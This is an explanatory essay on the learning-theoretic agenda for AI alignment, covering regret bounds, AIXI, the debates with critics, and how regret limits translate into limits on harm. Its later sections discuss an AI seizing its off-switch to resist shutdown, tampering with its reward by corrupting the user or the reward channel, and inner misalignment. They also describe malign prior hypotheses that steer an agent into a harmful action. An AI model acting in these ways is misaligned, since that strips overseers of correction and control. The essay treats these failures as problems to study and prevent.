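# Deriving alignment designs from provable learning guarantees

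## What a learning guarantee says about an agent

In the learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, researchers try to write a theorem about a learning agent that states what a safe AI system should do, and then look for systems that satisfy it. They use statistical learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs before its mistakes become rare, and reinforcement learning theory, which studies learners whose actions affect what happens to them next. The theorem is usually a regret bound, which is a limit on how much the agent loses by not knowing at the start what world it is in.

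The alignment problem, roughly as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames it, is how to build AI agents that act as their users intend. The underlying concern, described in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, is that AI systems may surpass humans at many important tasks while pursuing goals that humans would find very undesirable. Part of the problem is about learning, because a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several ways this can happen, such as a shift in the inputs or a badly specified reward.

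In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy published the agenda that gave the approach its present form. She treats alignment as one part of a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She starts with the properties an agent ought to have and uses particular algorithms mainly to prove that those properties are achievable.

### Agents, environments and regret

At each time step, an agent takes one action and receives one observation, choosing its actions in pursuit of a goal. The record so far is called the history. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer for a later branch of Kosoy's theory, defines the environment and the policy as functions. The environment takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. The policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action.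 Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any sequence of actions and observations.

A utility function scores whole courses of events. In most of the theory it is a sum of rewards, one per step, each between 0 and 1. The sum may stop after a fixed number of steps, called the time horizon, or run forever with a discount factor γ just below 1. With discounting, a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, so with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 percent of its full weight. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1.

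The agent does not know its environment. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it takes into account, and often a prior, which assigns each of them a probability before any data arrive. Regret measures what this ignorance costs. Write E[U | π, μ] for the expected utility of policy π in environment μ. Then

Reg(π, μ) = max over all policies π′ of E[U | π′, μ] − E[U | π, μ].

The first term is the score of a policy chosen with full knowledge of μ, so regret is never negative.

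### Two slot machines

Suppose one slot machine pays 0.2 more per round, on average, than another. A learner has 10,000 rounds and does not know which machine is better. It follows a rule called explore-then-commit, in which it pulls each machine m times and then plays the one with the higher average payout for the remaining rounds.

Take m = 460. The learner spends 460 rounds on the worse machine during the trials, which costs 460 × 0.2 = 92. After that it loses only if the trials misled it. If the noise in the payouts has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance 1, the chance of choosing the wrong machine is at most exp(−mΔ²/4), where Δ is the gap of 0.2. That comes to exp(−4.6), or about 1 percent. A wrong choice costs 0.2 in each of the 9,080 rounds left, 1,816 in total, and 1 percent of that is about 18. With n for the number of rounds, the standard bound is

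regret ≤ mΔ + (n − 2m) Δ exp(−mΔ²/4) ≈ 92 + 18 = 110,

or 0.011 a round. A learner that picked machines at random throughout would lose 1,000.

The 110 is an average over many imagined runs. In a run where the learner commits to the wrong machine it loses about 1,900, and the bound leaves room for one run in a hundred to go that way. (With exactly bell-shaped noise the true chance is nearer one in 800. Bounds of this kind are usually loose.)

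The calculation assumes that each machine's payouts are independent draws from a fixed distribution in which large deviations from the mean are rare. It also sets m to 460, which nearly minimizes the bound, but computing that value requires knowing both the horizon and the gap in advance. If the real gap is 0.07 and the learner still tries each machine 460 times, the bound rises to about 394. Two further assumptions do not appear in the formula. The first is that a bad pull loses 0.2 on average and has no other effect, because it leaves both machines unchanged. The second is that the payout is what the learner's owner actually wants. Both are safe assumptions for a gambler, but not for someone building a powerful AI.

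Other rules don't need the gap. The upper-confidence-bound rule always plays the machine whose average payout could, given the data, plausibly be the highest. With k machines, its regret over n rounds is at most 8√(nk log n) plus a small constant, whatever the gaps are. For two machines and 10,000 rounds this is about 3,400, which is more than the 2,000 that a player would lose by choosing the worse machine every time. The theorem is still true at 10,000 rounds, but it doesn't rule anything out until about 33,000.

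Learning theorists care most about how regret grows. In the slot-machine problem, regret equals 0.2 times the expected number of pulls of the worse machine. If it grows sublinearly, meaning that regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero, then the share of rounds in which the learner errs also goes to zero, and it is reasonable to say the learner "has learned which machine is better". A learner that pulls a random machine in one round out of ten, forever, does not meet this standard, because those random pulls alone add 0.01 to expected regret each round. Over 10,000 rounds that comes to 100, about the same as the bound for explore-then-commit, so comparing regret at that horizon alone could miss the difference between the two learners. Over a million rounds it comes to 10,000, whereas explore-then-commit, retuned to 921 trials per machine, has a bound of about 204.

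### Worst case, average case and learnability

The slot-machine bound holds for a particular gap. To make a claim about a whole hypothesis class, one can take the largest regret over its members, the worst-case regret, or average the regret over the prior. The average is the Bayesian regret:

BR(π) = Σ ζ(μ) Reg(π, μ),

where ζ(μ) is the prior probability of environment μ. The two can lie far apart. If an agent has a regret of 0.01 in an environment with prior probability 99 percent and a regret of 1 in the only other one, its Bayesian regret is about 0.02 and its worst-case regret is 1.

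Because regret is never negative, Reg(π, μ) can be at most BR(π)/ζ(μ). A small Bayesian regret therefore limits the regret in the true environment, but the limit is looser the less probable the prior made that environment. If the prior gave it one chance in a million, and utilities run from 0 to 1, the Bayesian regret has to fall below one millionth for the bound to rule out even the maximum regret of 1.

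A hypothesis class is learnable if a single algorithm's regret goes to zero whichever member is true. In the discounted setting, the limit is taken as γ approaches 1, and the algorithm may adapt its policy to γ. As γ increases, the agent cares about a longer future, so the time it spends learning matters less. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* shows that if a countable class is learnable, then a Bayes-optimal agent, one that maximizes expected utility under a prior, also learns it, provided the prior gives every member positive probability. Since some algorithm learns the class, that algorithm's Bayesian regret goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest possible Bayesian regret, so its Bayesian regret also goes to zero, and by the inequality above, so does its regret in each environment.

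Learnability is a property of the class alone, whether or not the class contains the true environment. When it does, the setting is called realizable. A learner whose hypotheses all describe machines with fixed payouts is in a realizable setting when it plays such machines. If it plays in a casino where the manager watches the players and adjusts the odds, none of its hypotheses is true. The bound of 110 then no longer applies, because it was proved only for fixed machines.

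### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a world where, unlike with slot machines, past actions can affect later rewards. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Regret over T steps is T times the best achievable long-run average reward, minus the total reward the agent collected.

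An agent exploring an MDP can end up in a bad state, and how much reward it loses depends on how quickly it can get back. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter to measure this. The diameter is the smallest number D such that, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. For a robot that moves one room per step along a corridor of ten rooms, the diameter is 9. If a door in the corridor locks permanently behind the robot, the diameter is infinite, because no policy can take the robot back through it.

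Their algorithm is optimistic: it keeps track of every MDP that still fits the data and follows the best policy for the most favorable one. The agent collects the reward it expects if the world is that good, and otherwise soon gathers data showing that it isn't. Mistakes do limited harm because no state is more than D steps away. With S states and A actions, the regret after T steps is at most of order DS√(AT), leaving out logarithms. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(DSAT). Both bounds grow sublinearly, with the square root of T, but the gap between them is substantial. For 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound falls to 0.1 per step after 16 million steps, while the lower bound reaches that level after 80,000.

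Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, closed this gap with the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time, needs no prior knowledge of the MDP and reaches the optimal rate. Their bound replaces the diameter with the greatest difference in long-run accumulated reward between any two starting states, which is never larger than the diameter and sometimes far smaller. But the bound has a second term, which grows as T to the power 9/20 and carries much larger factors of S and A. In the example just given, if the new quantity is 10, the second term is larger than the first until T reaches roughly 10⁷⁴ steps. The algorithm is therefore optimal only in the limit of large T, and the guarantee is a good deal weaker over any number of steps an agent will actually run.

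Any environment can be treated as an MDP if each complete history counts as a state. But then there are infinitely many states and no history ever recurs, so the diameter is infinite and the bounds are vacuous. The restrictive assumptions are that there are few states and that the agent can return to them.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, goes to the other extreme. It is an ideal agent whose hypothesis class contains every computable environment, meaning every environment a computer program could simulate. Its prior is Solomonoff's universal prior, under which an environment's probability falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that generates it, a formal version of Occam's razor. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) combines all the environments ν, weighted by their prior probabilities w(ν), into a single mixture ξ = Σ w(ν) ν, and defines AIXI as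 the policy that maximizes expected utility in ξ. AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because planning inside the mixture already accounts for the value of information. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a reference point.

No agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior than AIXI, but AIXI does not get the highest possible reward in every individual environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Its Bayesian regret is therefore as low as any agent's can be, yet it satisfies no regret bound over all computable environments. Hutter gives an example that shows why. In one world, going left on the first step leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever, and going right leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. In a second world the directions are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so in at least one of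 them it loses at least half of the attainable reward, however little it discounts future reward. Both worlds are computable and very simple. The wrong first step is a trap, meaning a mistake that no later learning can repair, so no agent can learn a class that contains both worlds.

A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually act optimally from wherever it has ended up. An agent in hell meets this standard, since nothing it does there makes any difference. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would meet a version of it in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) extends the negative result to all agents, proving that for all reasonable ways of discounting the future, none comes to act optimally in the limit in every computable environment.

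The choice of prior makes the problem worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior, which gives every computable environment some weight but puts most of it on environments where departing from a certain policy leads to hell. AIXI with this prior follows the policy and never tests that belief. Such a prior can be built for almost any computable policy whose rewards stay clear of zero. Leike concluded in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a prior. He also noted classes of environments that avoid the problem, such as MDPs in which the agent keeps returning to every state. Extra exploration partly solves the problem, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), but it doesn't help with the heaven-and-hell pair, where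 the first exploratory step permanently determines the outcome.

Kosoy's 2023 restatement of her agenda starts from AIXI and treats its defects as problems to solve. These include its lack of guarantees for particular environments, its need for unlimited computation, and a utility function that can refer only to what the agent itself observes. She is looking for an agent that a real computer could run, with a provable regret bound over a class of hypotheses rich enough to be useful in the actual world.

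## Why state theorems before building systems

Kosoy argues that theorems should come first because trial and error is a poor way to arrive at a powerful AI that is also safe. She grants that trial and error sometimes works, and gives the examples of cannons, which people built before Newtonian mechanics, and engines, which they built before thermodynamics.

### The argument for rigor

Kosoy's 2018 essay gives three reasons for wanting a rigorous theory, one of which is that there may be only one attempt. Trial and error works when people can try again after an error, and a powerful AI with the wrong goals might prevent that. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing, even when they are recoverable. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, all under the conditions the system will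 meet later.

Her second reason concerns those later conditions. Without a theory, she argues, it is very hard to know whether results from one system will hold for a larger one, or for one with a different design. In the slot machine example, ten thousand good rounds do not by themselves show how explore-then-commit will do over a million, but the regret bound limits the regret over a million rounds without anyone having to play them. A theorem's guarantee applies only where its assumptions hold, and the theorem is not evidence that they do.

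Her remaining reason is that the stakes are high enough, in her view, to require the most reliable design that researchers can finish before competing, unaligned projects succeed. High stakes alone favor whichever is more reliable, proof or testing, so this reason adds weight to the other two but can't replace them.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that a proof of an AI's safety would leave doubt only about the proof's assumptions. She contrasts this with a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption that nobody has noticed. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95 percent likely to be sound, the whole argument has about a 60 percent chance of being sound. A proof that rests on ten equally reliable assumptions does no better, but its assumptions are explicit, so people can check them one at a time and focus on the doubtful ones. Some of that checking will fall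 to other fields, such as physics and cognitive science, and it matters as much as the proof. Similarly, a sound cryptographic protocol won't protect a user whose password is easy to guess.

She also argues that a theory helps even people who never calculate anything with it. An engine designer who knows what heat, work and entropy are will think more clearly about engines, even informally. Will Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, makes a similar point about questions such as what it means to have goals. Everyday language lets anyone discuss such questions, but it is too imprecise to settle them. A precise term like "trap" turns a vague worry about letting an AI explore into the definite question of whether some available action would do irreversible damage. AISI also counts impossibility results among learning theory's possible contributions to alignment, and these need no working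 system. The heaven-and-hell pair, for instance, shows that no agent can learn every computable environment, so designers don't have to look for one.

### What the position allows

Kosoy expects the eventual AI design to contain some heuristics, meaning methods that nobody has proved will work. She accepts those that make the AI more capable without undermining any assumption of the safety analysis, so that if they fail, the AI is less capable but not unsafe. For example, if an AI may take only actions that a human has approved, a heuristic for choosing which approved action to try first could waste time, but one for guessing which other actions the human would have approved could break the safety guarantee. In a real system, these cases may be harder to tell apart, since a heuristic that makes an AI more capable may also lead it into situations that the analysis did not cover.

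Some quantities in the analysis will have to be measured, because they depend on people and the physical world. Kosoy suggests estimating them from the evolution of intelligence, the human brain, experiments with weak AI, and physics. She asks that the design stay reliable across cautious error margins, but such margins weaken the guarantee. The guarantee of 110 for the slot machines relied on knowing that the gap was 0.2. A gambler who knows only that the gap is between 0.1 and 0.2 can plan for 0.1 and try each machine 1,288 times. The guarantee then covers the whole range, but it weakens from 110 to 258.

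She would also accept unproven mathematical assumptions that have considerable evidence behind them, like the main conjectures of computational complexity theory. And she wants as much testing as possible, as a further safeguard in case the analysis contains an error.

### Starting from desiderata or from algorithms

Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), calls the more common approach to alignment research "algorithms-first". A researcher picks a kind of algorithm that could plausibly develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and works out how to make it safe. Byrnes himself starts from the learning algorithms of the human brain, and many others start from deep neural networks. He calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first" because it starts from desiderata, which are precise properties that would make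 an AI safe or useful in a stated sense.

Byrnes then plays down the distinction. Proving something desirable about an algorithm identifies a desideratum after the fact, and researchers who start from desiderata still have to keep actual algorithms and their failures in mind to avoid asking for properties that are too weak or impossible to satisfy. He thinks the remaining difference is how researchers deal with particular dangers, such as an AI that seizes control of its own off-switch. He expects to address that danger explicitly in both the design and the proof. In Kosoy's approach, the proof might never mention it, because if seizing the switch would lower the AI's score on a well-chosen objective, a bound that guarantees a high score already rules it out.

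This seems too easy to Byrnes. Suppose that some class of advanced AI tends to go wrong in a certain way, that the failure lowers performance, and that only one special component prevents it. Then a good regret bound can hold only for systems with that component, and anyone proving it will have to explain what the component does. Kosoy replied that a theorem covers every failure possible within its assumptions, including ones that nobody thought to list. She added that she does use the known dangers to check whether a model's assumptions rule out the problem from the start.

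Both views can be right. Byrnes's argument shows that starting from a desideratum doesn't spare researchers the work of dealing with hard failure modes, because they have to do it when they try to prove the bound. But with a desideratum, researchers can tell when they have finished, which they can't do with a list of known failures because the list may be incomplete.

### Successive approximation

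Nobody can yet prove that a realistic AI meets a desideratum strong enough for safety, so Kosoy works toward such a proof in stages. She begins with a grossly simplified model that keeps some of the core difficulty, solves the problem for that model, and then weakens its assumptions. She would stop once the model had no obvious shortcomings and serious efforts to improve it had failed.

Her work on agents that can hand decisions to a human shows the pattern. The most demanding version, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the human is more likely to take the best action than any other. With three options, the human might choose the best one half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Delegative reinforcement learning assumes only that the human sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap, so choosing the best option one time in twenty could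 be enough. A later version, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, covers a human who sometimes enters traps but judges near-term danger accurately. Each change brings the assumptions closer to how people actually behave, though even the last version requires a good deal of them.

Weaker assumptions make a theorem apply more widely, but they don't show that the model describes the right problem. Some questions, such as what a person's values are, have no agreed empirical test. Kosoy proposes to approach them roughly as scientists approach their own questions. She prefers simple theories that match intuition where intuition seems reliable, and she tests them on new cases to see whether their answers come to seem right on reflection. She admits that intuitions vary between people, which makes agreement harder.

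Critics doubt that this is enough of a check. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends a neighboring line of work on the mathematics of agents and writes that he finds it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to it. One commenter objected that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly many similar-looking ones don't, and only data can sort them. The commenter added that although powerful agents may not exist yet, people and current AI models do, and if a theory explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about AGI. Another commenter answered with a list of concepts that came from reasoning, including Turing machines and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because people then checked them against experiments. That is a fair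 point about physics, but it is weaker for Turing machines, whose theory Turing worked out before anyone had built a modern computer. The objection also applies more to Altair than to Kosoy, who wants empirical tests for any question about things people can observe.

### A dilemma about gaps in understanding

Kosoy's agenda includes problems that can seem remote from safety, such as how an agent can care about things it never observes. She defends including them by arguing that when researchers don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, any AI they design will either lack that aspect or have it without anyone knowing why or how. If the AI lacks it, the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AIs. If the AI has it, the AI is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained factor is likely to make designers miss it.

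The claim about weakness assumes a very demanding job for the AI. Byrnes suggests a more modest one, in which an AI helps people work faster and better while being no more dangerous than they would be on their own. Such a system could lack many features of natural agents and still be worth having, since it could help alignment researchers design its successor. Lacking such a feature also isn't always a weakness. Aircraft don't flap their wings, yet they carry more than any bird. Kosoy could answer that she means only fundamental aspects, those without which no agent could be powerful. But then researchers would have to know which aspects are fundamental before they could use the argument.

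Kosoy's claim about misalignment fits awkwardly with her own method. In her replies to Byrnes, she says she makes no strong claims about what happens inside a learning algorithm and offers regret bounds as a standard for it to meet. If someone proved a strong enough bound for a system with a mechanism nobody could explain, the system would still meet that standard. She might reply that proving the bound is a way of understanding the mechanism. But then her claim amounts to saying that an AI without a guarantee is probably misaligned, which is close to what the argument for rigor was supposed to establish. The dilemma does give a reason to take gaps in the theory seriously, but it gives no way to rank them, which is a drawback if time is short.

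### Whether intelligence has a theory

All of this assumes that intelligence has a mathematical theory. It might not, just as nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa or a tractable mathematics of Rococo architecture. Kosoy thinks intelligence differs from these because it is a natural concept, the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in a world one doesn't fully know, and she conjectures that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories. She is less sure that a strong AI could run on simple principles rather than many heuristics found by trial and error. In favor of simple principles, she mentions that humans evolved in one environment but can solve problems in very different ones.

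A reader of the 2018 essay objected that the brain looks like a pile of heuristics, so human success should count as evidence in their favor. Kosoy replied that the moon landing is less surprising if intelligence has a simple core than if it is a set of unrelated tricks, each tailored to one problem. If it were a set of tricks, evolution should have produced a creature that could solve prehistoric problems and almost nothing else. But if a simple core algorithm can solve a very broad range of problems, evolution could well have found it, because simple things are easier to find.

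The discussion then turned to an intermediate view, that intelligence consists of many innovations, each slightly useful across a fairly broad range of tasks. On this view, the human body also has many widely useful features and no simple core. Kosoy disagreed about the body, arguing that its core is a spine, jointed arms and legs, and fingers. She also argued that only a few innovations would matter if one measured performance coarsely, ignoring polynomial factors in running time and logarithmic factors in regret.

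The in-between view explains the moon landing about as well as a simple core does, so the evidence doesn't favor either one. Coarse measures also leave out a lot. Boone and Zhang's algorithm is optimal by such a measure, but its guarantee is much weaker over any realistic number of steps.

According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo named the wider disagreement "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He meant a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists have exact equations for momentum. Fitness is essential to biology, but biologists can't calculate it from a few simple traits because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was closer to fitness.

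Kosoy answered that biologists do have a mathematical theory of evolution, which describes how populations can change in general, however complicated each organism may be. She also appealed to Occam's razor, arguing that a general theory of planets should be simpler than a full description of the Earth, which has to include all the details specific to that planet. A theory of rationality concerns how to form correct beliefs about anything, including physics, so she expects its foundations to be simple too. Ngo, posting as ricraz, replied that most human reasoning draws intuitive links between vague concepts, which nobody is close to formalizing. He added that a tool for understanding something need not be simpler than the thing itself, since mathematics can analyze tic-tac-toe but is much more complex than the game.

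Ngo objected on practical grounds that a theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy preferred to compare AI to cars, because AI designers build from scratch. Carmakers need mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics, especially if they want to avoid explosions that are too rare for affordable tests to catch. Ngo also said that, as far as he knew, learning theory had not played an important role in the success of deep learning. Kosoy granted that its role was minor, and gave deep Q-learning as an example of that role. This neural-network method estimates how good each action is, and it adapts an older algorithm with proven guarantees.

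A theory could still state a simple desideratum even if every algorithm that satisfied it was complicated. Another skeptic pointed out that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n³ steps, and the methods that lower the exponent to 2.8 and then 2.4 are increasingly complicated. Kosoy allowed that more powerful intelligent programs might likewise be longer and harder to find, and said that a good theory should reveal this too.

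By 2020, Ngo doubted the limiting case of intelligence in particular. He wrote that some agents are more intelligent than others, but that "perfect rationality" may make no more sense than perfect fitness. This doubt bears on any program that starts from AIXI, including Kosoy's. In the 2025 discussion under Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticized.

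Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, thought the choice between momentum and fitness mattered less than it seemed. He thought rationality was closer to fitness, but pointed out that biologists needed the theory of evolution anyway. Rohin Shah's reply explains the disagreement more usefully. Engineers can stack one layer on another only if each layer behaves almost exactly as they predict. Logic gates are that reliable, so programmers can write a search engine without thinking about them. A looser theory supports conclusions one step away, as when evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but engineers can't build further layers on it. Shah expected any theory of rationality to be of this looser kind, and to be at least two steps away from a real AI system.

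Demski agreed that this was the crux. He had hoped for safety arguments that rest on a few very likely assumptions and don't require accurately predicting everything a system does. Shah doubted that anyone could state such assumptions about the system engineers actually build, let alone be confident in them. If Shah is right, even an elegant theory of agents would not prove that any particular system is safe.

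## How a regret bound becomes a safety guarantee

A regret bound limits how much utility an agent loses, so it bears on safety only if the utility is the right one. In most reinforcement learning theory, the reward is a number that arrives with each observation, and an agent with low regret is good at collecting it. Kosoy wants to measure regret in the user's utility function, which the agent doesn't receive. The agent has to infer it through some protocol, for instance by watching the user work or by handing some decisions to the user. If the agent still achieves low regret, it must have learned enough about what the user wants, and it can only rarely do the user serious harm.

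### From lost value to the chance of harm

Suppose that the utility of the agent's whole lifetime lies between 0 and 1. For any history h, let V(h) be the highest expected lifetime utility still attainable in the true environment, counting whatever the agent has already collected. Let Q(h, a) be the highest still attainable if the agent takes action a next. The value lost by the action is

L(h, a) = V(h) − Q(h, a).

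This is never negative, because V(h) is the value of the best available action.

At the start, V is the expected utility of the best policy. At the end, when nothing is left to decide, V is the utility the agent actually got. In between, each action lowers V by L, and then the environment's response moves it up or down by luck. The luck averages out to zero, because Q is already an average over the possible responses. The average total fall in V is the regret, so

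Reg(π, μ) = E[L(h₁, a₁) + L(h₂, a₂) + …].

Now take the runs in which the agent at some point loses at least D by a single action. In each of these runs the sum is at least D, and in all other runs it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least D times the probability of such a run, which gives

P(some action loses at least D) ≤ Reg(π, μ) / D.

With a regret of 0.001 and D = 0.5, the chance is at most 0.2 percent. The same limit applies to runs in which many small losses add up to 0.5, so it also covers gradual harm. This definition measures loss by how good a bet the action was, whatever the outcome, so the best bet loses nothing and a reckless action counts as a loss.

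The protection this gives depends on the utility scale. If 1 represents the best future humanity could have, destroying a city might reduce utility by 0.0001, and a regret of 0.001 then allows it with any probability. Keeping the chance of a loss that size below one in a thousand would require a regret below one in ten million. Discounting also reduces the loss from disasters that happen later. With γ = 0.9999, losing all reward from step 50,000 onward reduces lifetime utility by at most 0.7 percent, so a regret of 0.001 allows about a 15 percent chance of it.

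### Errors in the utility, the benchmark and the environment

Suppose the agent has low regret for an inferred utility function that differs from the user's by at most ε on every course of events. Switching to the user's function changes the best policy's score and the agent's score by at most ε each, so regret measured by the user's function is at most 2ε higher. If ε is 0.05, the regret limit rises from 0.001 to 0.101, and the limit on the chance of losing 0.5 or more rises from 0.2 percent to about 20 percent.

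The condition "on every course of events" is demanding. An inferred function could be right about everything except one disastrous outcome, to which it assigns a very high value. An agent that maximizes this function will bring about the disaster if it can. In Kosoy's practical example, a person enters the reward by hand. The agent can increase its reward by corrupting the person or the communication channel, which makes the reward signal wrong in exactly the situations the agent seeks out.

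Some theorems use a weaker benchmark than the best policy, such as what the user would have done alone. Low regret then means only that the agent does about as well as this benchmark on average, and the benchmark may be dangerous. The derivation of the safety guarantee also fails, because an action can now do better than the benchmark, and these gains can offset losses. For example, an agent that gains 0.5 in half of its runs and loses 0.5 in the other half has zero regret but a 50 percent chance of serious harm.

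A bound can still give some protection when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class but closely resembles a member. If no policy's expected utility differs by more than ε between the two, regret again rises by at most 2ε. But small differences at each step can add up to a large ε over a lifetime. Even when the true environment is in the class, a bound on Bayesian regret may give less protection than it seems to. If the Bayesian regret is 0.001 and the prior gave the true environment a probability of 1 percent, the regret there could be as high as 0.1, and the chance of losing 0.5 could be 20 percent.

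### The off-switch

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Kosoy argues indirectly that a good regret bound solves this problem, and the limit on harm makes the argument quantitative. Suppose that seizing the off switch would lower the user's expected utility by 0.3, because the user could no longer stop the agent when they should. An agent with a regret of 0.001 then seizes the switch with a probability of at most about 0.3 percent.

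This is weaker than a promise to leave the switch alone. If the user would need the switch only one time in a thousand, and would lose 0.5 without it, then seizing it causes an expected loss of 0.0005, which the bound doesn't rule out. The bound still limits the total damage, including damage the agent does once nobody can stop it. Kosoy seems content with that. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she writes that corrigibility doesn't seem to her an especially natural concept. She therefore expects it to be hard to formalize, though some weak versions might be feasible.

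Byrnes suspects that this argument is too easy, partly because of the existing proofs he has read. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, he remarks that published regret bounds look like ordinary statistical learning theory and contain nothing about AIs that tamper with their own reward or turn on people once they are strong enough. He doesn't expect that to last as AI advances. Kosoy replies that a theorem covers even the failures nobody listed, and she supports this with a comparison to cryptography. Security proofs there took a lot of work and still depend on unproven assumptions, such as that a certain function is hard to invert. Cryptographers trust those assumptions because many people have tried to break them. Assumptions about users and their values haven't yet been tested this way.

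### Algorithms with goals of their own

Byrnes accepts that an objective can be chosen so well that any system scoring high on it would be safe, which is known as outer alignment. His more specific objection is that the algorithm's own goal may not match that objective, which would be a failure of inner alignment. This can happen when training gives a neural network an internal planner whose goal only correlates with the objective. It can also happen when engineers build the planner themselves but have to define its goal in terms of a world model learned from data, using imperfect rules to connect the two.

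An algorithm that only updates a list of probabilities isn't trying to do anything, so it might avoid the problem. Byrnes doubts that such an algorithm could invent concepts as well as a human. He imagines an AI that must predict the consequences of its user's next action, when the user is about to type a new idea into a blog post on alignment. To predict well, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its implications. Byrnes compares developing ideas to learning a video game, because each thought makes further thoughts possible, and the learner often finds out only in hindsight which ones were worth having.

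Byrnes concludes that the AI needs reinforcement learning applied to its own thoughts. It would set itself subgoals, plan how to reach them, and learn which ways of thinking work. An AI that assists a microscope designer might study an abstract piece of mathematics because it suspects a connection with lenses. With the same abilities, it could work out that it would understand more if nobody were able to switch it off. He thinks nobody will prove a regret bound for algorithms like this without first solving inner alignment. Handing decisions to a human wouldn't be enough, because the agent would learn to imitate what people do but not how they come to understand things.

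Kosoy agrees that an AI will need to learn from its own thinking, and she is trying to model this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes "metacognitive agents", which have the usual external channel and an internal one through which they can run any program and observe the output. Such an agent learns about computations much as it learns about the world. Deciding what to think about becomes a kind of action, so theorems about actions can apply to it. Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. She lists starting points for research on these agents, and in a later note she wrote that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

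Her other reply is to the claim that a Bayesian picture has no room for inner misalignment. She says inner misalignment appears there as malign hypotheses in the prior.

### Malign hypotheses

A malign hypothesis predicts the agent's observations well but leads it to take harmful actions. Suppose a hypothesis M matches the true environment exactly for a thousand days, then predicts a large reward for an action that would be disastrous. The agent can't use observations from those thousand days to distinguish M from the truth, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. If these are the only two hypotheses, and the action gains 0.5 under M but loses 0.5 in reality, an agent that maximizes expected utility will take it whenever M has the higher prior probability. A bound on Bayesian regret does little to prevent this if the prior gives the truth little weight.

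Some hypotheses may be malign because they contain agents with plans of their own. Paul Christiano described how this could happen with Solomonoff's universal prior, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 post by Mark Xu, expands on the argument. Some short programs simulate universes, and in some of these universes intelligent beings evolve. If these beings want influence beyond their own universe, they can look for an agent elsewhere, such as one on Earth, that bases important decisions on the universal prior, and simulate everything it observes. The agent then can't tell whether it is on Earth or in the simulation. The simulators plan to make the simulation differ from Earth after some decisive moment, and to reward the agent there if it took the action they wanted at that moment. If the agent thinks it is probably in the simulation, it takes that action even when it is actually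 on Earth.

The simulation could be more probable than Earth because, under the universal prior, each bit saved in a program's length doubles its probability. The true hypothesis must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the agent's observations occur. The simulators concentrate on agents that make important decisions, and that description may single out this agent in fewer bits. If the simulation's program were 20 bits shorter than Earth's, the simulation would be about a million times more probable.

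*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the objection that nobody can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. This rules out the literal version of the argument. But a real AI would have to use a computable approximation, and those beings might be able to run that. However, a practical approximation would leave out programs that take too long to run, and a program that simulates a civilization could well be one of them.

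Kosoy's main defense is to have the agent hand control to a human advisor when its hypotheses disagree about something important. In the simulation attack, this handover happens at the decisive moment. The advisor then behaves as a person on Earth would, which lets the agent discard the simulation hypothesis. She concedes that the attack might still work if the simulation hypothesis is overwhelmingly more probable than the true one.

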